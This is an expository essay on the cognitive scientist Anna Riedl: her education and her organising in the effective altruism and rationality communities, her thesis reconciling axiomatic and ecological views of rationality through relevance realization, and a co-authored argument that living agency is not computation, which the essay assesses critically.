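# Anna Riedl: her work on rationality, effective altruism and AI

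## Education, community organising and research posts

Anna Riedl is a cognitive scientist in Vienna who studies how people judge and decide under what is usually called radical uncertainty, when nobody can assign probabilities to a known list of outcomes. Unlike a roulette player, someone choosing a profession at twenty knows neither every possible outcome nor the odds, and many of life's larger decisions are closer to that choice. Alongside this research, Riedl spent years as an organiser, founding Effective Altruism Austria and helping to run Vienna's rationality meetup. Some of her best-documented talks have been to audiences from those communities.

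Cognitive science is the study of the mind and its processes. In *Cognitive Science taught me how little I know (and I love it)*, a short piece for the University of Vienna's blog, Riedl (2020) places it at the intersection of psychology, neuroscience, artificial intelligence, philosophy, linguistics, economics, education and anthropology. Her example is Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, a machine that imitated how a neuron processes information. She traces today's deep learning to it.

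Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its members ask, for instance, which charity saves the most lives for a given sum, or which career would let a person help most. The rationality community is a loose international network that formed around the website LessWrong. Its members try to form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions, partly by reading psychological research on errors in human judgment. Many people, including Riedl, belong to both groups.

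### Education

Riedl earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at the University of Vienna, though she doesn't give the year. She then entered MEi:CogSci, the Middle European interdisciplinary master's programme in cognitive science, a joint degree for which she studied in Vienna and, on an Erasmus exchange, in Bratislava. The programme has disciplinary, methodological and integrative parts, and its students visited laboratories across Austria. Some of these laboratories scanned children's brains, and at another, the Kea Lab, she watched birds coordinate as a group to solve a task.

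In *Rationality and Cognitive Science (with Anna Riedl)* (2021), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on his podcast Clearer Thinking, Riedl recalled starting her studies in cognitive science with a "super arrogant mindset". She had already read the cognitive psychology books and expected an easy time with more of the same, but the studies were closer to a course in the philosophy of science. Each discipline had its own idea of what a mind is and what counts as explaining one, and she found that she kept reading the others' work through a psychologist's assumptions. She came to see cognitive science as partly applied epistemology, because students have to change their own way of knowing to follow it.

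Riedl's master's thesis, *Rationality as Relevance Realization* (2022), set out to reconcile two rival theories of human rationality. She wrote part of the text with John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. Her supervisor was Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher at the University of Vienna. The title page lists her as "Anna Riedl BSc" and the degree as Master of Science.

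That master's is the highest degree on record for her. The only sign of a doctorate is her undated profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where she writes as annaleptikon. The profile is labelled "Pursuing a doctoral degree (e.g. PhD)" and "Seeking work", but in the text underneath she writes that she is looking for what to do next and that "this could be a PhD or any other role" suited to her profile. She was probably not enrolled in a doctorate when she wrote this, and her own words are better evidence than a stock label.

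Later sources weakly support the same conclusion. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, June 2024), which argues that living agency is not computation, still gave the master's programme as her affiliation, though academics often list the place where they began a piece of work. Reletter's *AnnaLeptikon*, a directory entry for her Substack newsletter as it stood in May 2026, reproduces her description of the newsletter as field notes on cognition, strength, morality, meaning and the divine, and does not mention doctoral work. She has no known doctoral thesis or doctoral enrolment, so "Dr" would be the wrong title for her.

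### Community organising

Riedl began organising well before the thesis. Her earliest firmly dated post was in the Global Shapers Community, a network of young people that the World Economic Forum runs through hubs in individual cities. According to *Anna Riedl*, the Forum's profile of her as a former member, she led the Vienna hub as curator in 2017 and was its impact officer in 2020.

The notes to *Anna Riedl*, Benjamin James Kuper-Smith's interview with her on the BJKS Podcast, list her as the founder of Effective Altruism Austria and co-organiser of the Rationality Vienna meetup. The notes are undated, but they link to an interview she gave in May 2021 and describe her as still finishing her master's, so the conversation dates from 2021 or 2022 and the group is at least that old. Kuper-Smith doesn't say when the group was founded or what it did under her. EA groups of this kind generally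 hold open meetups where newcomers discuss donations and career choices, and some also advise members individually.

Riedl writes on the EA Forum that she worked full-time for many years in community building, communication and outreach for the movement. She doesn't say which years or who paid her, so it is unclear how the work fitted around her studies. According to her World Economic Forum profile, she worked for non-governmental organisations, teaching people who wanted to change something to take a quantitative and strategic approach to their impact. She also taught them to think outside any one ideology, a habit she called "cognitive sovereignty". Introducing her in 2021, Greenberg said she had founded and led several organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but didn't name them.

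At the EA Global conference in London in 2021, Riedl and the entrepreneur Emerson Spartz started an informal meetup on EA and complexity science, the study of systems that are hard to predict because their behaviour arises from many interacting parts. The meetup inspired an essay by a participant, Michael Hinge, and the organisers later ran a chat group and a server under the name "ComplexitEA". EA's best-known method is to estimate and compare the effects of different actions. Complexity science gives reasons to doubt how much can be estimated this way, and Riedl later based a criticism of the movement on similar doubts.

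The Rationality Vienna group mattered to her research more directly. In her thesis acknowledgements, she thanks it first, ahead of her teachers, for years of discussing the subject "with enjoyment and intellectual virtue". The thesis addresses a dispute among psychologists over whether people are systematically irrational, a question close to the founding concern of the rationality community.

### Research posts

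Accounts of her career mention two posts outside the university, but little is known about either. She was a researcher at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Decision Support in Vienna, according to a single speaker biography from WSA, the organisation behind the World Summit Awards for digital projects. The biography gives no dates, description of her work there or publication. It uses the past tense for the research post and the present for her membership of the Global Shapers, which suggests that she had left the institute but still belonged to the network when it was written. The 2024 paper with Jaeger does not list the institute among its authors' affiliations.

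On 2 February 2025, Riedl announced on Bluesky that she had recently joined the Sky Meadow Institute as a research consultant. Its founder, Brendan Graham Dempsey, who writes on meaning and religion, had invited her onto his podcast to discuss where their work overlapped and to present autopoiethics, her name for an approach to ethics that starts from the upkeep of self-maintaining systems. She didn't say whether the consultancy was a salaried position or something as informal as an occasional conversation.

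### The map of cognitive science

During her studies, Riedl's most widely shared work online was a picture of cognitive science. She decided to draw it during her stay in Bratislava, possibly near the end, after noticing that she still could not say what the field was. Course Chunks' *ANNA RIEDL (2019)*, an entry in a catalogue of learning materials, dates the picture to 2019 and gives its span as 1930 to 2020, with a prehistory at one end and a prediction at the other.

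Time runs along the horizontal axis. The picture is divided roughly by discipline, including psychology, artificial intelligence, mathematics, neuroscience and biology. Bubbles represent the main publications, and coloured blobs beneath them show which paradigm each work is connected with. Riedl told Greenberg that choosing the dimensions took her a long time. She considered sorting everything by whether it concerned artificial or biological systems, but dropped the idea because the field depends on similarities between the two. For example, a model of a neuron may be interesting precisely because it also describes a machine.

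In her later work, Riedl takes sides among these paradigms. Behaviourists, who came before cognitive science proper, measured stimulus and response and made no assumptions about what happened in between. Cognitivists described what happened in between as information processing. Adherents of a later family of approaches, called 4E (embodied, embedded, enactive and extended), doubt that the mind can be separated from the body and surroundings in which it works. Riedl illustrated "extended" with a smartphone. Most people would say that the phone in their hand is not part of their mind, but they start to hesitate if the same device is shrunk and wired to the brain inside the skull. She admitted that these terms had at first struck her as esoteric. By 2021 she saw the paradigms as, in part, different perspectives on the same phenomena.

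The map reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and did well on Reddit's cognitive science forum, where researchers from several countries discussed it with her. Prompting such discussion was part of the map's use. She argued that a person can state only one belief at a time in conversation, whereas a large diagram shows all their beliefs at once, so an expert can point directly to a gap. She also drew on a 1987 paper by Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon, which compares a drawing of a mechanical device with a written description containing the same information. A reader can follow the mechanism in the drawing almost at a glance, but has to work it out from the text.

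Greenberg was not wholly persuaded. He said that attractive graphics are often hard to read and that whoever draws one can influence the conclusion. Charts of inequality in the United States, for example, rise steeply or stay nearly flat depending on choices such as how to count employer-paid health insurance. Riedl replied that this was a criticism of people with agendas, not of information design itself. That reply seems a little quick, because somebody had to decide which publications deserved a bubble on her own map and which paradigm each belonged to, and such decisions can mislead even without an agenda. Her point about correction is a better answer, since a mistake on a public map is at least easy to find. The map has also been sold as a print on T-shirts, blankets and a shower curtain.

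### Talks and reading sessions

After her thesis, Riedl presented its argument outside the university. In January 2023 she lectured at Rationality Vienna, hosted by Matthias Samwald and Manuel Mörtelmaier. The audience included Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In September she gave the same talk, with some changes in wording, at Fluidity Forum, a gathering on rationality and metarationality organised by Matt Arnold. Metarationality is roughly the skill of judging when a given way of reasoning applies. Her talk was about relevance realization, Vervaeke's name for the continuing process by which an organism notices what matters to it and ignores the rest.

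She published the recordings with corrections. At Fluidity Forum she had said that, having grasped the importance of relevance, she could hardly sympathise any more with people who put truth first. In *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, the post she published with the videos under the name annaleptikon, she retracts this: "This is false; truth crucially matters". She holds that many truths have no bearing on what to do, so truth alone cannot guide action, but that a person who ignores truth will also misjudge what is relevant.

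Riedl reportedly gave the keynote at the 2024 LessWrong Community Weekend, an annual meeting of the rationality community in Berlin. The source is *Research Call Friday 27th June*, an announcement of her June 2025 online talk on the forum of a network called Second Renaissance. The host mentions the keynote in passing to show that Riedl is well known among rationalists, but doesn't give its title or subject. The online talk lasted about half an hour, followed by about half an hour of discussion, and covered her work with Vervaeke and autopoiethics.

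Between these two events, Riedl had a long conversation with the AI researcher Balázs Kégl, I, scientist's *Anna Riedl* (2024), in which they went over the paper she had just published with Jaeger. When asked what came next, she spoke about naturalizing decision-making. In that paper's vocabulary, this would mean explaining choice by what living things are and do, rather than as a calculation.

Throughout 2025 she also used Bluesky to announce online discussions of the founding papers of complexity science, held by the podcast Brain Inspired. On 2 April the physicist Susanne Still joined a session on Leo Szilárd's 1929 paper about whether an intelligent being could lower the entropy of a physical system by measuring it. In May the group read Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 paper, which showed that networks of idealised neurons can carry out logical operations. Riedl pointed out that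 its diagrams had inspired John von Neumann's logic design for digital computers. Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on the mathematical theory of communication followed in July, and in November Darren Lott led a discussion of Marvin Minsky's 1961 survey, "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". It is not clear from Riedl's posts, which are invitations, how much of the series she organised herself. McCulloch, Pitts and Minsky were central to establishing the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, though Riedl had co-written a paper arguing against that idea a year earlier.

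## How she combines rival theories of human rationality

In her master's thesis, Riedl tries to reconcile two rival theories of rationality. The thesis is theoretical and reports no new experiments. She and John Vervaeke posted a shorter version as a preprint, *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, on 31 March 2022, and she reused that title for her later talks. She wrote the thesis alone except for sections 5.5 to 6.2, which contain the last part of the argument, about relevance. She wrote those with Vervaeke and puts her share at 80%.

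### The Great Rationality Debate

Psychologists call the decades-old dispute between the two theories the Great Rationality Debate. One side takes the axiomatic view, that people are rational to the degree that their choices obey formal rules of logic, probability and preference. Under one such rule, transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. On Clearer Thinking, Riedl explained that researchers measure rationality this way because they can't directly observe whether a person is getting as much as possible of what they want, which would require knowing all the person's goals and constraints. But anyone whose preferences obey the axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, the value to them of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. So researchers look for violations of the axioms instead.

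From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found many systematic errors, or biases, in human judgment. They argued that these errors come from heuristics, rules of thumb that mostly serve people well. Keith Stanovich later studied how much people differ in how prone they are to such errors, and how they might reduce them.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, is the best-known defender of the ecological view, which holds that a way of deciding is rational if it works well in the environment where it is used. One of his examples is a baseball player running to catch a high ball. The player can watch the ball and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant, without having to calculate where the ball will land from its speed, its spin and the wind.

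Spencer Greenberg illustrated the disagreement for Riedl with a medical test. Suppose that one person in 10 million has a certain cancer, and that a test is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. If doctors screened 10 million people, the test would probably flag the one who was ill, but it would also flag 1% of the healthy, about 100,000 people. A randomly chosen person who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having the cancer, though many people's first impulse is to say that the person very likely has it.

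The axiomatic side takes the usual mistake as evidence that people neglect how rare the disease is. The ecological side attributes it to the use of percentages, because people do better with counts of cases, which are closer to what they meet in life. Riedl accepted this as one of the ecological side's reasons for thinking that people are less biased than they seem. Counts do help, but most attempts still fail. In a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, people solved 24% of such problems with counts and 4% with probabilities.

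Riedl thinks the two sides abstract from the same phenomenon in different ways rather than disagreeing about facts, and that neither account reduces to the other. Her method comes from the philosopher of science William Wimsatt, who recommends comparing several descriptions of one thing to separate its real features from by-products of each description's assumptions. He compares this to combining several satellite pictures of Mars, which averages out random noise and strengthens faint features. She concedes that a full unification "ultimately fails", but expects each side to gain from incorporating the other's findings.

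In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) criticises an earlier attempt to reconcile the two sides, and his criticism also applies to Riedl's. Three philosophers had suggested that one side saw human rationality as a glass half empty and the other as a glass half full. Gigerenzer replies that the two sides disagree about what is in the glass, meaning what should count as good reasoning. Riedl could accept this, since a disagreement over standards isn't a disagreement over facts either, and it would even explain why her unification fails.

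Still, the two sides do seem to disagree about some empirical questions, such as whether biases replicate and whether they do any harm. Riedl writes that worries about whether the research on biases replicates "can be safely ignored", citing a large 2020 replication. That study covered prospect theory, which is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, but the literature on biases is much wider. Gigerenzer reports that his group could not replicate a famous 1973 experiment on how people judge the frequency of letters. He and two colleagues also searched more than a thousand articles for evidence that breaking the axioms makes people poorer, less healthy or shorter-lived, and found none.

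### The cost of thinking

Riedl starts to bring the sides together with computational rationality, the view that the best decision method is the one that does best after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points. A snap judgment that is right 80% of the time is worth 8 points on average. Careful analysis that is right 90% of the time is worth 9, but only 7 if we deduct 2 points for effort and delay. The snap judgment is then more rational, as it would be for any deduction of more than 1 point.

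She takes the idea mainly from a 2015 paper by Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum. Their example is a driver on the way to an important presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for miles. Each further second of thought improves the decision by less than the one before, while the harm from delay keeps growing, so the net value of thinking peaks and then falls. In *The paradigm shift in rationality with Anna Riedl*, a conversation with Vervaeke on The Cognitive Science Show, she gave the example of someone thinking about how to help an injured person while that person bleeds.

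Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply this standard to people under the name resource-rational analysis, and their work on anchoring is Riedl's best evidence for it. When people estimate an unfamiliar quantity, they often start from a number they have in mind and adjust it, usually too little. If each adjustment takes time and removes a bit less error than the last, at some point another adjustment isn't worth the time, and the answer will still lean towards the starting number. This predicts that people should adjust further when mistakes matter more. In experiments they did, and their anchoring bias shrank. Their answers were still biased in the statistical sense, but that doesn't mean they should have thought for longer.

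Greenberg objected that people also err when they have plenty of time, and gave sunk costs as an example. Someone may think for months about leaving a failing project and still stay because leaving would feel like wasting what they had put into it, even though that investment is gone either way. Riedl answered that earlier choices limit what a person can do next, and that people often cannot know whether a project will turn out well, so it may make sense to continue after years of work. She added that she was not saying that continuing because of sunk costs is never a fallacy.

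Her reply probably explains away some supposed cases of the fallacy, but it doesn't answer the objection. If years of work have made a project more promising than the alternatives, a person who continues is weighing future benefits, which is rational on the axiomatic view too. The fallacy is to count the lost investment itself, and neither a shortage of time nor an uncertain future explains why people do that. When Greenberg proposed a plainer test, whether people could have done better by their own values with the time and information they had, Riedl agreed that they often could have. She called herself "agnostic" on whether humans are irrational in general.

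### Why a simple rule can beat a complex one

Riedl thinks further thought can make a judgment worse as well as better, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy described so far is only part of the problem. Vervaeke told her that this part of her work had excited him because he had accepted the usual trade-off himself.

Her reason comes from statistics. Imagine that someone applies the same prediction method again and again, each time learning from a different sample of past cases. The error of its predictions then has three parts:

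expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between a method's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely its predictions spread around that average from sample to sample, and noise is the randomness that no method can predict. Simple methods tend to have high bias because they ignore things that matter, while complex methods tend to have high variance because they also fit random quirks in their sample, which is called overfitting.

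Say a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, while a complex rule has a bias of 1 and a variance of 16. Leaving aside the noise, which is the same for both, the simple rule's error is 9 + 1 = 10 and the complex rule's is 1 + 16 = 17. With much more data, the complex rule's variance might drop to 4. Its error would then be 5, lower than the simple rule's.

Riedl takes a real case from finance. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues (2009) compared 14 models for dividing money among investments, including Harry Markowitz's Nobel-winning one, with the rule of giving an equal share to each. Across seven sets of data, none of the models was consistently better than equal shares. With 25 assets, the optimising models would have needed about 3,000 months of data to win, which is 250 years. Yet researchers on the axiomatic side had named the equal split the "naive diversification bias". Henry Brighton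 and Gigerenzer call this habit of looking only at bias and forgetting variance the "bias bias". (Riedl at one point describes it as underfitting, though her argument requires overfitting.)

Another of her cases, from Brighton, concerns the search for a serial offender's home. One method takes the average position of the crimes. A more elaborate one calculates the probability that the offender lives in each cell of the map. In an example with 15 crimes, the elaborate method was almost exactly right and the average was about 1.5 kilometres out. Over many cases, though, the better method depended on how much the police knew, and the average did better whenever they had fewer than nine crimes to go on.

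She generalises this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. According to these theorems, any two methods of search or prediction perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Riedl concludes that no single method for thinking more rationally can work in every environment.

The theorems probably support less than she needs. Their average gives full weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and people don't live in such a world. One method could therefore be better than another across all the problems people will face. The theorems also favor neither simple nor complex methods, so they cannot show that simple rules are more robust. That part of her case depends on the bias-variance formula and on examples like the portfolios, where data are scarce.

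Someone could also object that computational rationality already covers all this, since it would favour any rule that is more accurate and takes less effort. Riedl answers that a person can only compare rules this way if they already know what sort of environment they are in. She borrows Herbert Simon's image of rational behaviour as a pair of scissors, whose blades are the mind's limits and the structure of the task. Computational rationality deals with the mind's limits but takes the structure of the task for granted.

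### Small worlds, large worlds and the frame problem

In all these examples, somebody had already set up the problem. The investor had a list of assets and the police had a map. A problem whose options, outcomes and probabilities are all given is called a small world, and any other problem is a large world. Gigerenzer also counts a world as small if only the probabilities are missing. Leonard Savage, who laid the foundations of modern Bayesian decision theory, thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his method beyond small worlds. He also admitted that he had no criteria for choosing which small world to work in, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

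For Riedl, that choice is the centre of rationality. She connects it with the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is how an agent can pick out what matters in a situation without checking everything that doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the problem in 1984 with a story about a robot that needs a battery, which is on a wagon with a bomb. The robot pulls the wagon towards itself without considering that the bomb will come too. When its designers make it consider side effects, it stands still, working through an endless number of them. When they tell it to consider only the relevant ones, it stands still again, because it is busy sorting the relevant from the irrelevant.

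Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards had proposed an answer in 2012. They argue that no one could list what makes something relevant. Talking with Riedl on The Cognitive Science Show, Vervaeke gave the example of "it's windy today", whose logic stays the same while its importance depends on whether the listener is going sailing or staying in. A rule for finding what is relevant doesn't help much, because the agent would need another rule to tell when that one applies. Similarly, in biology, no fixed set of traits makes every organism fit, but natural selection explains how fit organisms come about. Vervaeke and his colleagues look for a similar process that produces relevance.

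That process is relevance realization. On their account, things stand out as relevant because the brain keeps balancing opposed demands, such as exploiting what already works and exploring alternatives, not because it calculates relevance itself. One group of these demands favours efficiency and the other favours resilience when circumstances change. Riedl sees the same conflict in the Great Rationality Debate between optimisers and defenders of robust rules. She concludes that a mind has to keep balancing the two, and that neither can fully replace the other.

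Her clearest illustration of changing from one framing to another is a puzzle she put to Greenberg. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes cover it exactly, each lying on two neighbouring squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Most people start laying dominoes in their heads and soon lose track. But every domino covers one light and one dark square, so 31 dominoes must cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the remaining board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the task is impossible. Greenberg, a mathematician, saw the principle at once and pointed out that it also holds for many other pairs of squares.

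The answer becomes obvious without any change to the board. The solver sees that only the colours matter, though they had seemed decorative, and no longer needs to check arrangements of dominoes. The example has a weakness, however, because the puzzle is a small world, in which all the rules and possible moves are known from the start. A computer could settle it by trying the arrangements. The puzzle illustrates how an insight can shrink a search, but not how people cope when the possible outcomes are unknown.

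Riedl's discussion of framing effects comes nearer to that. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 of them, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same certain outcome was described as 400 deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. On the axiomatic view, the wording should make no difference. Riedl asks her reader to imagine hearing one of these descriptions at a board meeting. A colleague's choice of words may reflect what she knows, or it may be an attempt to manipulate the decision. The listener should treat the wording as evidence in the first case and ignore it in the second, but can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies.

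Riedl keeps the axioms, but regards probability theory as a cultural tool to be used once someone has turned a large world into a small one. She told Vervaeke that calculating within a well-posed problem is the "soft problem" of rationality and that arriving at such a problem is the hard one. She therefore also keeps much of the axiomatic side's practical advice. For instance, she values Stanovich's recommendation to deliberately look for other explanations of the same evidence, because doing so can help a person out of a bad framing.

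### What the synthesis adds

Riedl is right that both sides leave something out. Gigerenzer describes the mind as a toolbox of heuristics, each suited to certain environments, but a person has to recognise which environment they are in before they can choose the right heuristic. The axiomatic side begins with options and outcomes that someone has already listed. Riedl asks how people recognise their environment and identify those options and outcomes, which gives both sides a question they can work on together.

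It is harder to find a fact that her synthesis explains and the older theories could not. The anchoring experiments come from resource-rational analysis, and the examples of the portfolios and the offender's home come from research on simple rules. Gigerenzer cites several studies in which people inferred unstated information from wording, so the ecological theory already had an explanation for framing effects.

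The best candidate is her account of why people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Riedl suggests that what is good for an organism depends on its keeping itself alive. A serious loss could kill it, and no gain can make up for that, so it makes sense to give threats priority. This is plausible, but an evolutionary psychologist could say much the same without mentioning relevance realization. Riedl also doesn't derive how much more losses should weigh, or when the difference should disappear.

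Relevance realization is still closer to a description of what a solution must do than to a solution. Biologists can measure selection and predict some of its effects, but Riedl's thesis does not measure the opposed demands or predict when a person will drop one framing for another. Supporters of computational rationality also have at least a partial reply to the robot story. As Riedl notes, evolution or engineering can fit an agent's methods to its needs in advance, so the agent would not have to work out from nothing what to ignore.

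Vervaeke thought the proposal more plausible because he and Riedl had reached similar conclusions before they knew each other. Their agreement is weak evidence, since both started from Simon's work on the limits of rationality and she had read Vervaeke's papers before she contacted him.

No known experiment has tested the synthesis. One might vary how hard it is to explore alternatives and see whether people's ability to reframe a problem changes in the way the theory implies. The preprint has no known journal version, although annaleptikon promised in her post about the 2023 talks that "multiple publications" were forthcoming. The 2024 paper by Jaeger and colleagues later appeared in *Frontiers in Psychology*, but the journal classed it as "Hypothesis and Theory".

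## Why she and her co-authors hold that living agency is not computation

In her thesis, Riedl saw many uses for formal methods once someone has turned a large world into a small one. The 2024 paper is about how that first step happens. Jaeger and colleagues argue that living things do it by keeping themselves alive, and that no algorithm can fully capture how. They conclude that agency, thinking and consciousness are not fundamentally computation. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

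The contributor statement lists the same roles for all five authors, from developing the ideas to revising the text, so it doesn't show which parts are Riedl's. Some ideas clearly came from her co-authors. Relevance realization is Vervaeke's, and Denis Walsh, a philosopher in Toronto, had already published the organism-centred account of evolution that they use. Alex Djedovic had written a doctoral thesis on natural agency. Riedl's influence is easiest to see in the conclusion, which extends to all organisms what she and Vervaeke had argued about human rationality.

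### What counts as an algorithm and as an agent

Riedl and her co-authors define an algorithm as a finite set of symbols encoding operations that a universal Turing machine could carry out. This is an idealised computer, devised by Alan Turing, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Given enough time and memory, it could run any ordinary program, including a neural network.

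Riedl and her co-authors define an agent as a living system that can start actions according to its own internal norms. The most basic norm is survival, so whatever keeps an organism alive is good for it. A thermostat is not an agent in this sense, because somebody else chose the temperature it maintains.

These definitions already contain part of the conclusion. If only a living system can be an agent, no program is one, however it behaves. *Varieties of agency* (Gangopadhyay, Knappik and Puusepp, 2025) introduces the collection in which the paper appeared and describes a more cautious contribution by Wong. He argues that deciding whether AI systems are agents requires examining both their internal organisation and their behaviour, and he warns against assumptions that settle the question in advance. Jaeger, Riedl and their co-authors judge agency almost entirely by internal organisation.

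They also hold that algorithms, by definition, exist only in small worlds. Someone has to supply a program's symbols and rules, so in their view it never encounters an ill-defined problem. They think this holds even for machine learning without labelled examples, where the programmers frame the problem only indirectly.

This is true of the symbols, but less clearly true of what they are about. A language model works with a fixed set of word fragments, yet people can use them to tell it about a failing marriage or an unfamiliar illness. English books use only 26 letters, but their subjects are not confined to a small world. The authors could answer that the model only manipulates symbols whose meaning depends on human readers. That may be right, but it is a further premise about meaning that doesn't follow from the definition of an algorithm.

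### Why framing a problem resists formal rules

Someone who wakes at night to a noise downstairs might need to consider the hour, the cat, or a burglary in the next street. Riedl and her co-authors give several reasons why no procedure could start from a complete list of such features. Nobody can write the list in advance, and it may be infinite, because a scene can be divided ever more finely. Features that matter in different situations may have nothing in common, and nobody knows beforehand how they are related, so a procedure can't simply infer one from another. Riedl and her co-authors also rely on the regress from Vervaeke's earlier work, in which every rule for finding what is relevant requires a further rule.

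Riedl and her co-authors also draw an analogy with mathematics. David Hilbert hoped to base all of mathematics on a complete and consistent set of formal rules. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Riedl and her co-authors ask why the large world should be completely formalisable if even mathematics is not. But Gödel's theorem concerns what follows from a set of axioms, so it doesn't settle whether the behaviour of a bacterium or a person follows a computable rule.

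The regress is a better argument. But organisms must stop deliberating somewhere, and the bacterium in the authors' example stops at an inherited reflex. A program can likewise stop at whatever responses its training has built in. So the regress rules out endless deliberation for organisms and programs alike, but it doesn't show that whatever ends the deliberation must be non-computable.

### How a cell makes itself

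In Vervaeke's 2012 account, relevance comes from the brain balancing opposed strategies. In 2024, Riedl and her co-authors, including Vervaeke himself, argued that this account is insufficient because it still treats the balancing as an algorithm and takes the agent's goals for granted. They look to biology to explain where goals come from.

They start from autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually makes and maintains its own parts. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the 1970s. A cell's enzymes speed up the reactions that provide material and energy for making more enzymes. The cell also builds the membrane that holds the enzymes together, and without it the reactions would stop. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its own wax or wick.

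Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, began putting this circle into mathematics in 1958. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, set out his scheme as three linked mappings:

f : A → B

Φ : B → H(A, B)

β : H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

A stands for raw materials, B for the cell's products, and H(A, B) for the processes that could turn A into B. Metabolism, f, turns raw materials into products. Repair, Φ, uses the products to renew metabolism. Something then has to renew repair, and any process added to do this would itself need renewing.

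Rosen avoided this by getting β from a product b that the cell already contains. Repair acting on b yields metabolism, so Φ(b) = f. If no other repair process would yield the same f from b, then b and f together are enough to recover Φ, and nothing outside the cell has to make it. That condition is demanding, and the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr has since developed a version of Rosen's model that doesn't need it and that separates making a cell's parts from assembling them.

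Rosen concluded that no algorithm can completely capture a system closed in this way, though a simulation may approximate parts of it. Much of the paper depends on this conclusion. The authors write that he showed this with mathematical rigour, but they also call it a conjecture and add "if true" when drawing its consequences.

Rosen's claim is a premise that others dispute, not an established theorem. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed this kind of closure in the lambda calculus, a formal language with the same power as a Turing machine. They saw no obstacle in principle to simulating it, though they suggested that a fuller definition of life might create one. Jaeger, Riedl and their co-authors cite that article, and the journal's copy of their paper names Longo as one of its two reviewers.

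*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that each reaction in a cell may be mechanical while the closure of those reactions is not, so even a model with all the right mechanisms only simulates life. Even if that is correct, a simulation might reproduce what an organism does. The dispute is partly over whether thinking is more like a storm, which makes nobody wet when simulated, or a calculation, which still gives the right answer.

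### From staying alive to noticing what matters

Riedl and her co-authors trace goals and motivation to the danger that a system that makes itself may fail to keep doing so. They argue that nothing is good or bad for something that cannot perish or come to harm, so nothing can be relevant to it. In their view, an algorithm has nothing at stake and runs only when someone starts it. This is a philosophical premise, not one they derive from Rosen's mathematics.

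To pursue a goal, an organism also has to anticipate. A bacterium swims up a gradient of sugar by changing how often it switches direction. Its inherited machinery embodies an expectation that more food lies ahead, because that was usually true for its ancestors, though the bacterium itself doesn't know or intend anything. The expectation can be wrong, since the food may run out or there may be something poisonous at the top.

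Adaptation involves an organism's surroundings. The authors use the psychologist James Gibson's word "affordances" for what an environment offers an organism, such as a way through an open door. When sugar and poison occur in the same place, a bacterium has to favour one response over another. Whatever it does changes its situation, and therefore what it can do next and which goals make sense. The authors identify relevance realization with this continuing adjustment of goals, actions and affordances. They think it occurs in every organism and that human reasoning is a much more elaborate form of it. They also suggest that consciousness arose in the same way, but call this speculative.

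Riedl and her co-authors say that nobody can list all the possibilities in advance, because organisms keep creating new opportunities. For example, when two microbes merged to form the ancestor of complex cells, they made new ways of living possible, such as that of the amoeba, which reaches out with temporary limbs. They take this open-endedness as another reason why life is beyond algorithms.

But a process can be unpredictable and still be computable. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, even though every program follows its rules exactly. The authors make the stronger claim that the possibilities don't form a well-defined set. A critic could reply that only our descriptions are new, since the atoms obey the same laws before and after the merger. The authors accept that their account breaks no physical law. They have to show that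 a complete simulation of the physics would still miss something about the organism, and for that they return to Rosen.

### Is their notion of computation too narrow?

In a review on his website, Amahury López-Díaz, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, accepts much of this picture of life. He objects that the authors consider only conventional machines that follow fixed instructions in sequence. If computation also includes parallel procedures with changeable rules, he thinks it can handle shifting relevance and a cell's circular self-production.

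He proposes a set of communicating X-machines, which are automata with memories that exchange messages. In López-Díaz and colleagues' model, each catalyst counts how often it has acted and "dies" after a fixed number of uses. They conclude that life is hypercomputation, which is computation that no Turing machine can perform. The objection therefore wouldn't show that ordinary AI could have living agency, because they agree with Jaeger and Riedl's group that Turing machines cannot represent life.

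However, one Turing machine can simulate any finite number of ordinary machines exchanging messages by working through their steps in turn. Running them in parallel saves time but doesn't make anything newly computable. A network can compute more than a Turing machine only if one of its parts or inputs already goes beyond what a Turing machine can compute, and the counters in this model don't. If such machines do capture a cell's self-production, that is a reason to doubt Rosen's claim, not evidence that life is hypercomputation.

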